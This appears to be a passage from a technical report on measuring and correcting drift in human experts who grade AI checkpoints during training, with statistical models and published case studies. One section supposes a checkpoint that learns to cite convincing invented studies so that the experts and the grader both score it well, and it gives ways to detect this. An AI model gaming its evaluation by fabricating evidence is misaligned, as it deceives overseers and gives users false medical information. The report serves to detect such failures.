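*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used hidden repeats in a study of writing style. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology as annoying, legitimate, unsure or garbled. They worked in two batches on different days, without knowing which papers the sentences came from. In each batch, 40 sentences that each annotator saw early on reappeared later under new identifiers.

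| Result | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats that kept their label | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| 2026 uses labelled annoying, first batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| 2026 uses labelled annoying, second batch | 11.6% | 10.0% |

Most of the other changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The repeats therefore show some inconsistency within a batch but little sign that either annotator was becoming more easily annoyed.

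Yet the second annotator's rate of annoyance nearly doubled from the first batch to the second. Each repeated sentence was in the same batch as its original, so the repeats couldn't show whether the annotator's standard had changed between batches. The second batch also contained different sentences, a larger share of them from 2026, and the rise was small enough that chance might explain it.

The annotators later labelled a third set, in which the first annotator found 17.9% of the 2026 uses annoying and the second found 5.0%. The set had no repeats from the earlier batches, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from the annotators and how much from the new sentences.

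To measure drift across checkpoints, an anchor item's first and second grades must come from different rounds, because repeats within a day mainly measure consistency and fatigue. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) uses a longer interval, comparing the labels annotators gave the same texts before and after the main annotation work.

### Unchanged models on Chatbot Arena

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides large-scale evidence that unchanged references can correct for drift. It analyses 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024 and compare pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

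For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. Among returning voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address, it rose by 1.90 points a month. The trend was almost as strong after the researchers controlled for prompt language, difficulty and length.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether some models could serve as references for others. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly drift using only pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse. Afterwards, three still did and one seemed to be improving.

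These references were fixed models that answered new prompts, so they were more like fresh outputs from an old checkpoint than like anchor items. Chen and colleagues note that fixed answers to fixed prompts would be a stricter reference. The voters were members of the public with no detailed rubric, so a panel of specialists may drift less. Still, the result suggests that drift can be similar enough across models for one correction to remove most of it.

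### When experts recognise an anchor

An expert who remembers giving an output a 7 may give it a 7 again, even if a similar new output would now get a 6. If experts recognise a fraction *c* of the anchors and repeat their old grades for those, the measured drift is (1 − *c*) times the real drift. In the first invented case, recognising a third of the anchors would reduce the estimate from 0.9 to 0.6. The corrected gap would then be 0.3, and the developer might blame a sound grader.

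*Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification* (Szczepańska-Ciszewska, Glinkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which five newly trained raters graded 78 heat images twice, a week apart and in a new random order. Of the 390 pairs of grades, 325 were the same, 49 were one grade lower the second time and 16 were one grade higher. The average therefore fell by less than a tenth of a grade. One of the five raters gave 21 of the 49 lower grades.

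The researchers warn that raters may have recognised some images, which would make their grading look more consistent than it was. Five training images came from the same archive and could reappear among the images to be graded. The researchers recommend a longer interval, a larger pool of images and a separate set for training.

A developer can take the same precautions and also avoid using any anchor more than twice. But re-grading 60 different first-round outputs in each of five later rounds would require grading 300 outputs in the first round. The developer can grade fewer by linking the rounds in a chain, re-grading some second-round outputs in the third round, some third-round outputs in the fourth, and so on. Adding up the changes gives the total drift, but each link adds error. With 60 anchors per link, the standard error grows from 0.13 after one link to about 0.29 after five.

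After the final round, the developer can ask the experts which outputs they remember grading before. If excluding those outputs makes the drift estimate much larger, recognition has probably been hiding some of the drift.

### When early outputs don't resemble later ones

Re-grading first-round outputs can't fully reveal a change in grading that mostly affects a style the model learned later. The one-point deduction for vague advice in the earlier example is such a change. If the developer knows which feature matters, they can still use the anchors to make a better correction.

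The developer can estimate the drift separately for anchors with and without the fault, then average the two estimates, weighting each by the share of the new checkpoint's outputs it applies to. For the fifth checkpoint, where 60% of the outputs were vague, the correction would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.6 points, instead of 0.1.

Only 10% of the first checkpoint's outputs were vague, so a random set of 60 anchors would contain about six vague ones, and it makes sense to add more. Choosing these because they are vague, without regard to their grades, largely avoids regression toward the mean. The developer must then weight the results to match the original mix of outputs, because vague ones are overrepresented among the anchors.

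Often nobody knows in advance which feature of the outputs will affect drift, but anchors from several checkpoints can show whether drift depends on the kind of output. For example, experts could grade outputs from the first and third checkpoints in the third round, then re-grade the same outputs in the sixth. If the average grade falls by 0.2 points for the first checkpoint's outputs and by 0.6 for the third's, applying a single correction to the whole sixth round would be wrong.

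Anchors taken from later checkpoints can only reveal drift since the experts first graded them. The experts first see the fifth checkpoint's outputs in the fifth round, so nobody can know exactly how they would have graded those outputs in the first round. A developer who expects a particular exploit, such as confident advice without a recommendation, can have another model write examples before training and include them in the first round of grading. This helps only if the model being trained later learns a similar exploit.

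### When the experts are deceived

Suppose the sixth checkpoint has learned to support its medical advice with convincing but invented studies. The experts and the grader both give these answers a 7, but anyone who looked up the studies would give them a 4. The experts grade the old anchors as before, so the estimated drift is zero. The visible gap between the experts' and the grader's scores is also zero, and correcting it for drift leaves it unchanged.

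The anchors have correctly shown that the experts' standard is stable. But experts applying their first-round standard would also have been deceived, so the error is already included in the quality term in the equations. Adding more anchors, or taking them from other checkpoints, wouldn't solve this.

A more thorough check might show whether the usual grading misses errors. The developer can choose 20 new outputs at random and give a second expert enough time to look up every reference and recalculate every dose. If this expert's grades are much lower than the ordinary ones, the usual procedure is missing errors. Checking 20 outputs from the first checkpoint in the same way would show whether the problem is new.

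Including answers with known faults also helps. Chen and colleagues suggest using them to determine whether harsher votes come from higher standards or closer scrutiny. In checkpoint grading, a developer could insert a wrong dose into a few otherwise good answers and count how many the experts catch. These test answers need to resemble the newest outputs, because an expert who catches a clumsy error may still miss a well-disguised one.

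### Correct, retrain or re-grade

| Response | Main cost | Which grades it improves | When it is most useful | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the estimated drift | Re-grading the anchors | The current round's averages | All grades have shifted by a similar amount | The drift may differ between kinds of output |
| Retrain the experts | The panel's time | Future grades | An expert has misread a criterion or become careless | The experts may overcorrect |
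| Re-grade an earlier round | About 100 gradings | The earlier round's grades | The experts have adopted a better standard | Experts may remember their old grades |

Subtracting the estimated drift is the quickest response, but it also adds the estimate's error to the corrected grades. If only the averages matter, the correction tends to help when the real drift is larger than the standard error, which is 0.13 points with 60 anchors. The correction can't make inconsistent grades more consistent, so a developer should also check whether the paired differences have become more spread out since the previous round, even if their average is close to zero.

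Retraining can help with inconsistency. The developer can look for a pattern in the anchors whose grades changed most, then discuss similar outputs with the experts. Discussing the anchors themselves would make them recognisable in the next round. Retraining doesn't correct grades already given, and its effects may not last. The classroom raters continued to drift despite regular calibration. The experts need to grade anchors again after retraining because the old drift estimate no longer applies.

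Replacing the panel might not restore the original standard either. On Chatbot Arena, people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 percentage points for each month later they joined. They may have been different kinds of people, but they may also have become used to better models elsewhere. New experts should grade some anchors before the developer combines their grades with the old panel's.

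When the experts have adopted a better standard, adjusting their grades to match the first round would discard what they have learned. If they now rightly penalise vague advice, for example, it is better to add that criterion to the rubric and have them re-grade the earlier outputs. This takes more time, but it works even when the new criterion affects some checkpoints more than others.

If re-grading is too expensive, the developer can start a new series of grades and not compare it directly with the old one. When the scoring of a repeated question has changed too much, testing organisations similarly treat it as a new question or drop it. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing results under both a fixed standard and the current one, because people's needs may have changed. In a training run, the first-round standard shows whether the grader's accuracy has changed since the start, while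 the current standard shows whether the experts would now accept the model's answers.

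## Statistical models that separate severity from quality

Re-graded anchors give one drift estimate per round. When several experts grade several checkpoints over many weeks, the grades also allow other comparisons, such as between two experts who graded the same output. A statistical model can combine these comparisons to estimate each expert's severity and each checkpoint's quality together, but it can't make up for missing comparisons.

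### A linear model of grades

The simplest model gives each checkpoint one quality and each expert one severity. The grade that expert *r* gives an output from checkpoint *k* is

**grade = Q(k) − s(r) + noise**

One expert serves as the reference, with a severity of zero. A computer then finds the qualities and severities that best predict the grades, usually by minimising the sum of the squared errors.

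Suppose two checkpoints both deserve a 6, and expert B is one point stricter than expert A. A grades 80 of the first checkpoint's 100 outputs but only 20 of the second's, and B grades the rest. The averages are 5.8 and 5.2, so the second checkpoint seems worse. But B's grades are a point below A's for both checkpoints, so the linear model attributes the whole drop to the change in graders.

This way of separating severity from quality works if the developer assigns outputs to experts without regard to quality and each expert's severity stays the same. It also requires severity to lower every grade by the same amount, which can't be true near the ends of a scale.

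Suppose experts mark a criterion pass or fail, and under their original standard 50% of early outputs and 95% of late ones would pass. The experts then become stricter, and the early pass rate falls to 27%. The late pass rate might fall only to 87%, because stricter grading mostly affects borderline outputs, and most late outputs are well above the border. A developer who measured the 23-point drop on early outputs and added it back to the late rate would get an impossible pass rate of 110%.

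### The many-facet Rasch model

The numbers in that example come from a single change in severity, measured in log-odds. The odds of a pass are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing, and their logarithm has no upper or lower limit. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds lowers a 50% pass rate to 27% and a 95% pass rate to 87%.

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, uses this scale for grades with any number of ordered categories. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes, gives the standard equation. In this report's notation, it is

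**log[P(x) / P(x − 1)] = θ(n) − β(i) − s(r) − τ(x)**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(x) | Probability that expert *r* gives output *n* a grade of *x* on criterion *i* |
| P(x − 1) | Probability that the same expert gives it the next grade down |
| θ(n) | Quality of output *n* |
| β(i) | Difficulty of criterion *i*, which is higher if good grades on it are harder to earn |
| s(r) | Severity of expert *r* |
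| τ(x) | Difficulty of the step from grade *x* − 1 to grade *x* |

Suppose an output's quality is 1.5, the criterion's difficulty is 0.5, the step from a 3 to a 4 has a difficulty of 0.5, and the expert's severity is zero. The log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 0.5, so if the expert gives one of those two grades, the chance of a 4 is 62%. For an expert with a severity of 1, the log-odds are −0.5 and the chance is 38%. A checkpoint's quality is the average of its outputs' θ values.

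The Council of Europe guide applies the model to essays from TestDaF, an exam for learners of German. Two of the 18 raters gave almost the same average mark, 3.45 and 3.48, but their estimated severities were 1.83 and −1.02. Their averages were close because the more lenient rater had received weaker essays. With essays of average quality, the stricter rater would have averaged 3.15 and the more lenient one 3.94. Across all 18 raters, severities differed by up to 4.64 units, nearly a third of the range in the examinees' ability, even though the raters had trained extensively.

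The developer can also use the model to detect a loss of consistency. For each expert, the developer compares the actual grades with those the model predicts, squares the differences, and divides by the random variation the model predicts. The result should be about 1. By a common rule of thumb, values above 1.5 suggest erratic grading and values below 0.5 suggest too little variation, for instance because an expert rarely leaves the middle of the scale. Calculating this ratio separately for each round would show whether an expert is becoming careless without becoming stricter.

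### Adding time to the model

The basic equation gives each expert a single severity for the whole campaign. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting Differential Rater Functioning over Time (DRIFT)*, used a Rasch model to look for changes in raters over time. A simple way to model such changes is to subtract one more term, s(t), for the panel's average severity in round *t*. This term shows whether the panel as a whole has drifted, but not which experts drifted.

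Replacing s(r) with s(r, t) gives each expert a separate severity in each round. In their study of California essays, Hoskens and Wilson also let severity vary by exam question. This much detail requires a lot of data. Four experts and six rounds require estimating 24 severities, and separate values for ten criteria would raise that to 240.

Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, reduces the problem by assuming that a rater's severity in one period is probably close to what it was in the period before. Each new severity comes from a bell curve centred on the previous one:

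**s(r, t) ~ Normal(s(r, t − 1), σ(r))**

The standard deviation σ(r) measures how much rater *r*'s severity tends to change between periods, and the model estimates it from the data. Suppose an expert's severity was 0.2 in round three and σ is 0.1. Before any new grades arrive, the model puts the round-four severity between 0 and 0.4 with about 95% probability. If a handful of harsh grades then suggest a severity of 0.8, the estimate stays well below that, but a hundred such grades would move it most of the way there.

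Uto compared this model with one that treats every period's severity as independent, using simulated scores for 100 to 500 essays. The table shows the typical error in the estimates, on a scale where the essays' true quality has a standard deviation of 1.

| Raters per essay | Error in severity, independent periods | Error in severity, linked periods | Error in quality, independent periods | Error in quality, linked periods |
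|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 or 10 | 0.244 | 0.165 | 0.329 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 0.336 | 0.247 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| 2 | 0.401 | 0.277 | 0.569 | 0.552 |

Linking the periods cut the error in severity estimates by about 30% but barely improved the estimates of individual essays' quality. Uto also generated the scores from the linked model, which favours that model.

A more convincing test used real raters. Ten people scored 134 student essays over four days, each in a different random order. Uto asked five more to misgrade in specific ways, such as becoming stricter every day. The model's estimates matched these instructions well. Estimated severity rose from −1.19 to 0.32 for the rater told to become stricter and fell from 0.73 to −0.03 for the rater told to become more lenient. Among the ten ordinary raters, one changed noticeably from day to day, three changed a little, and six were fairly stable.

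The linked model also fitted the real scores better than earlier models, but most of the improvement came from giving each rater separate step difficulties, τ(r, x), which allow for habits like avoiding the highest and lowest grades. Uto measured fit with WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data and is lower for better models. For the ten ordinary raters, the separate step difficulties lowered WAIC from 3,279 to 3,152, and linking the periods lowered it further to 3,134. A developer might therefore gain more from modelling how each expert uses the scale than from refining the model of drift.

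The analyst must also choose how much drift to expect. In Uto's simulations, a strong expectation of stability smoothed away real changes, while a very weak one made stable raters seem to fluctuate. The model suits gradual drift better than a sudden change after retraining. The Council of Europe guide suggests that when a rater needs correction partway through, the analyst can enter that rater as two, one before the correction and one after.

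A newer model covers changes within a session. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, let a rater's bias depend on the quality of the previous item, which could capture assimilation or contrast. They also multiply the log-odds by a discrimination term, which can change gradually as raters learn or tire. If discrimination falls from 1 to 0.5, an output one unit above the border between two grades gets the higher grade 62% of the time instead of 73%. Mignemi and colleagues tested the model on simulated data, ratings of smells and a clinical assessment. A developer would need to record the order in which each expert graded the outputs to use the model on checkpoints.

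### Why the rounds need a link

Giving each expert a separate severity parameter doesn't solve the problem of grading only one checkpoint per round. Suppose experts A and B grade the first checkpoint in round one, with averages of 5.0 and 4.4, and the second in round two, with averages of 5.6 and 5.0. At least three explanations fit these averages exactly: the second checkpoint is 0.6 points better, both experts became 0.6 points more lenient, or a smaller improvement and a smaller shift in leniency add up to 0.6 points.

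| Explanation | Quality of checkpoint 1 | Quality of checkpoint 2 | Change in both experts' severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model improved | 5.0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| The experts became more lenient | 5.0 | 5.0 | −0.6 |
| The model improved even more, and the experts became stricter | 5.0 | 6.0 | +0.4 |

A third expert would add two averages but also two unknown severities. The log-odds equation has the same weakness, because adding the same number to both θ and s leaves every probability unchanged.

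The developer could assume that neither expert's severity changed, which leaves only the first explanation. The developer can't check this assumption from the difference between A and B, because it is 0.6 points in both rounds under all three explanations. A constant difference is evidence that the experts haven't drifted apart, but both could still have shifted in the same direction by the same amount.

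Suppose both experts also regrade some of the first checkpoint's outputs in round two. If A's average for those outputs falls from 5.0 to 4.6 and B's from 4.4 to 4.0, both have become 0.4 points stricter, so the third explanation is right.

Outputs and people provide different kinds of link:

- **Shared outputs within a round** show how two experts' severities differ at that time, but not whether both have changed since an earlier round.
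- **Experts who work in several rounds** link the rounds only if their severity stays constant.
- **Anchor items** link the rounds even when every expert drifts, as long as the experts still judge old and new outputs by the same standard.
- **Fresh outputs from an old checkpoint** do the same with less precision.

Every expert and output must connect to all the others through some chain of these links. Otherwise, the unconnected parts of the data have no common scale. In the TestDaF data, one rater marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Without those marks, the raters would have split into three unconnected groups, and a low average in one group could have come from either strict raters or weak essays.

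### Assumptions that can replace a link

A program may still produce estimates from unlinked rounds by relying on an assumption the developer hasn't noticed. Analysts usually set the average severity of all raters to zero to give the scale a starting point. If a developer does this separately in each round, the panel's estimated average severity can't change between rounds, and any drift the raters share is included in the estimates of checkpoint quality.

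Uto's model instead assumes that every essay's quality comes from the same bell curve. That was reasonable in Uto's experiment because random ordering kept the average quality of the essays about the same each day. But if each round contains a new and better checkpoint, the model will tend to attribute some of the improvement to leniency. The size of this error depends on the number of outputs and the amount of drift the analyst assumed in advance, not on evidence about the experts. Giving each checkpoint its own average quality removes the assumption, but the developer then needs a real link between rounds.

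In *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, Uto and Aramaki (2024) consider two groups that share no essays or raters. They train an automatic scorer on one group's essays and estimated abilities, then use its predictions for the other group to put both on the same scale. This was about as accurate as linking the groups through a few shared examinees.

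The same method would be circular in checkpoint grading. If the developer used the grader to link the rounds and the grader became more generous, the experts would seem to have become stricter. A separate scorer trained on early outputs might also become less accurate on later ones.

Once anchors have linked the rounds, the developer can safely add the grader to the model as another rater. Sachdeva and Boudol's *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a similar approach with nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. The comments' scores and the criteria's difficulties were fixed at values from human ratings, and each model's severity was then estimated on that scale. For checkpoint grading, the developer would fix each output's quality at the experts' drift-corrected estimate and let the grader's severity vary between checkpoints. If that severity falls steadily as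 training continues, the grader is becoming too generous.

Sachdeva and Boudol also found that the nine models agreed well on whether comments called for violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), but that the steps between the five possible answers were out of order. A higher answer did not consistently require a more hateful comment, so the answers didn't work as a five-point scale, which measuring agreement alone would not have shown.

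### When the panel changes

Experts leave, join and return over a long campaign. Testing organisations often use returning raters to link a new exam session to earlier ones, but this fails if their severity has changed. O'Neill (1999), in *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time*, describes a case with four returning raters, two of whom have shifted by about the same amount relative to the other two. Either one pair has become more lenient or the other has become stricter, and the scores fit both explanations equally well.

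Suppose raters A and C now grade half a point higher relative to B and D than they did in the first round. If this is because B and D have become stricter, the new checkpoint's quality is half a point higher than if A and C have become more lenient.

O'Neill recommends using many returning raters, so that one or two who change will stand out, and checking which ones have been stable in the past. An erratic rater can still be useful within a session, but the analyst should treat that person as a new rater each time. This works for exams with dozens of raters, but in a panel of four specialists, two who change are half the panel, and a shared change in expectations could affect everyone. Anchors are a more direct way to tell whether severity or quality has changed.

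A new expert should grade the anchors and some of the new outputs that the current panel is grading. An expert who returns after three months away should also regrade anchors, because their standard may have changed.

### A re-analysis of OpenAI's summary ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the many-facet Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI collected for a 2020 study of text summarisation. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 "policies", which included language models trained in different ways, human writers, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

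For 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa was only 0.31 to 0.50, depending on the quality being rated. In the Rasch model, some raters were consistently lenient and others severe. One rater was unusually strict and strongly preferred the middle of the scale.

T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries of similar articles. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. A developer using the raw scores might therefore have chosen a different training method.

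Rater severity alone may not have caused such a large change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they received, so much of their strictness should already have cancelled out in the raw comparison. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each policy, because the data couldn't support a single model of all the policies. Uto and Aramaki explain that separately fitted models generally have different scales unless something links them, so some of the change in ranking may come from fitting the models separately. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept.

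The study examined fixed differences between raters, not drift. Its model had no term for time, so it could not have detected whether all 15 raters became stricter during the project.

### The AI interviewer and its two reviewers

Zhang and Esposito's study of an AI job interviewer is the closest of these examples to checkpoint grading, because people scored the same AI system repeatedly as it changed. The system, Zara, conducts live video interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. Their checklist covered nine areas, such as response delays, audio quality and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into one index, measured in standard deviations.

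Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when Reviewer B joined and began scoring about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch. Within the batches that A and B shared, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower on average. Scores depended much more on the reviewer than on the date. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

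Zhang and Esposito used a linear model:

**score = θ(t) + γ(r) + noise**

θ(t) is the interviewer's reliability in batch *t*, and γ(r) is the reviewer's effect. They add γ, whereas the equations for checkpoint grading subtract severity, so the signs are opposite. B's effect of −0.79 in their model is a severity of +0.79 here.

Reliability was estimated in two stages. The first stage used least squares to find one value for each batch and one for each reviewer, with reviewer A as the reference. Each batch's value is the average score it would have received if reviewer A had scored everything. The second stage smoothed the batch values over time by assuming that reliability moves in random steps from one batch to the next. This smoothing moves imprecise batch estimates further toward their neighbours than precise ones.

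This resembles Uto's method, except that Uto smooths the raters' severity and Zhang and Esposito smooth the system's quality. The drawback is that smoothing can blur sudden changes, and in Zhang and Esposito's own results the interviewer's index changed mostly in a few jumps, the largest of them 0.34 standard deviations in late May. In a training run, smoothing could make a sudden drop in quality look gradual.

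#### How the new reviewer hid the improvement

The raw scores barely changed, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations per month. The trend was 0.102 after adjusting for the reviewers, and 0.124 in reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment. The smoothed index rose by 0.53 standard deviations from the first batch to the last complete one.

B scored none of the 9 May batch but 112 of the 260 recordings in the 10 August batch, or 43%. B's extra strictness of 0.79 therefore lowered the August average by 0.34 (43% of 0.79). The adjusted score rose by 0.48 over the same period, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 (rounding accounts for the 0.01 discrepancy).

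#### Strictness that depended on the question

B was stricter about some things than others. B's scores were 1.40 standard deviations below A's for response delays but only 0.13 below for conversation structure. The two agreed closely on whether the video froze or fell out of sync with the sound. They differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long.

B was even more lenient than A in one respect, reporting critical failures in 2.0% of recordings, compared with 5.0% for A. Part of the difference came from which batches each had scored, but B's rate was still 2.2 percentage points lower within the same batches. Subtracting a single severity value from all of B's scores would therefore have corrected some areas too much and others too little. For checkpoint grading, this is a reason to estimate severity separately for factual criteria and matters of taste, if there are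 enough grades.

On a test version of the interviewer, scored almost entirely by one reviewer, the average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the checklist index hardly changed. A statistical model can adjust only the scores it receives, so one given only the checklist scores could not have found this problem.

#### A gap that did not stay constant

The linear model assumes that B is always stricter than A by the same amount. Zhang and Esposito tested this in the nine batches that both reviewers scored. B was stricter every time, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more variation than chance would easily explain (p = 0.015), so they rejected the assumption of an exactly constant gap.

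The gap showed no steady trend, so the model works reasonably well for changes over several months, but it is less reliable for a single batch. On 1 June, the gap was 0.53 instead of the pooled 0.77. Since B scored about half of that batch, using the pooled gap would shift the batch's adjusted average by about 0.12 standard deviations, more than a typical month's improvement. An error like this matters most when a developer uses only the latest round to decide whether to stop a training run, as is often the case.

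#### Drift that both reviewers shared

As Zhang and Esposito acknowledge, the adjustment can't remove drift that A and B shared. If both had become more lenient by 0.1 standard deviations a month, that alone would have produced about the same trend in both the adjusted scores and A's own scores.

Other evidence suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. The share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure, which engineers had worked on, fell from 63% to 23%. Between May and September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. But the mix of applicants changed over the same months, and people who have a bad interview don't always complain, so neither measure shows how much of the trend came from the interviewer.

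Zara was a deployed product, not a model in training, and the reviewers were not checking an automatic grader. Zara's behaviour also changed between recorded software updates, perhaps because of unlogged changes or different applicants, whereas a saved checkpoint doesn't change in this way.
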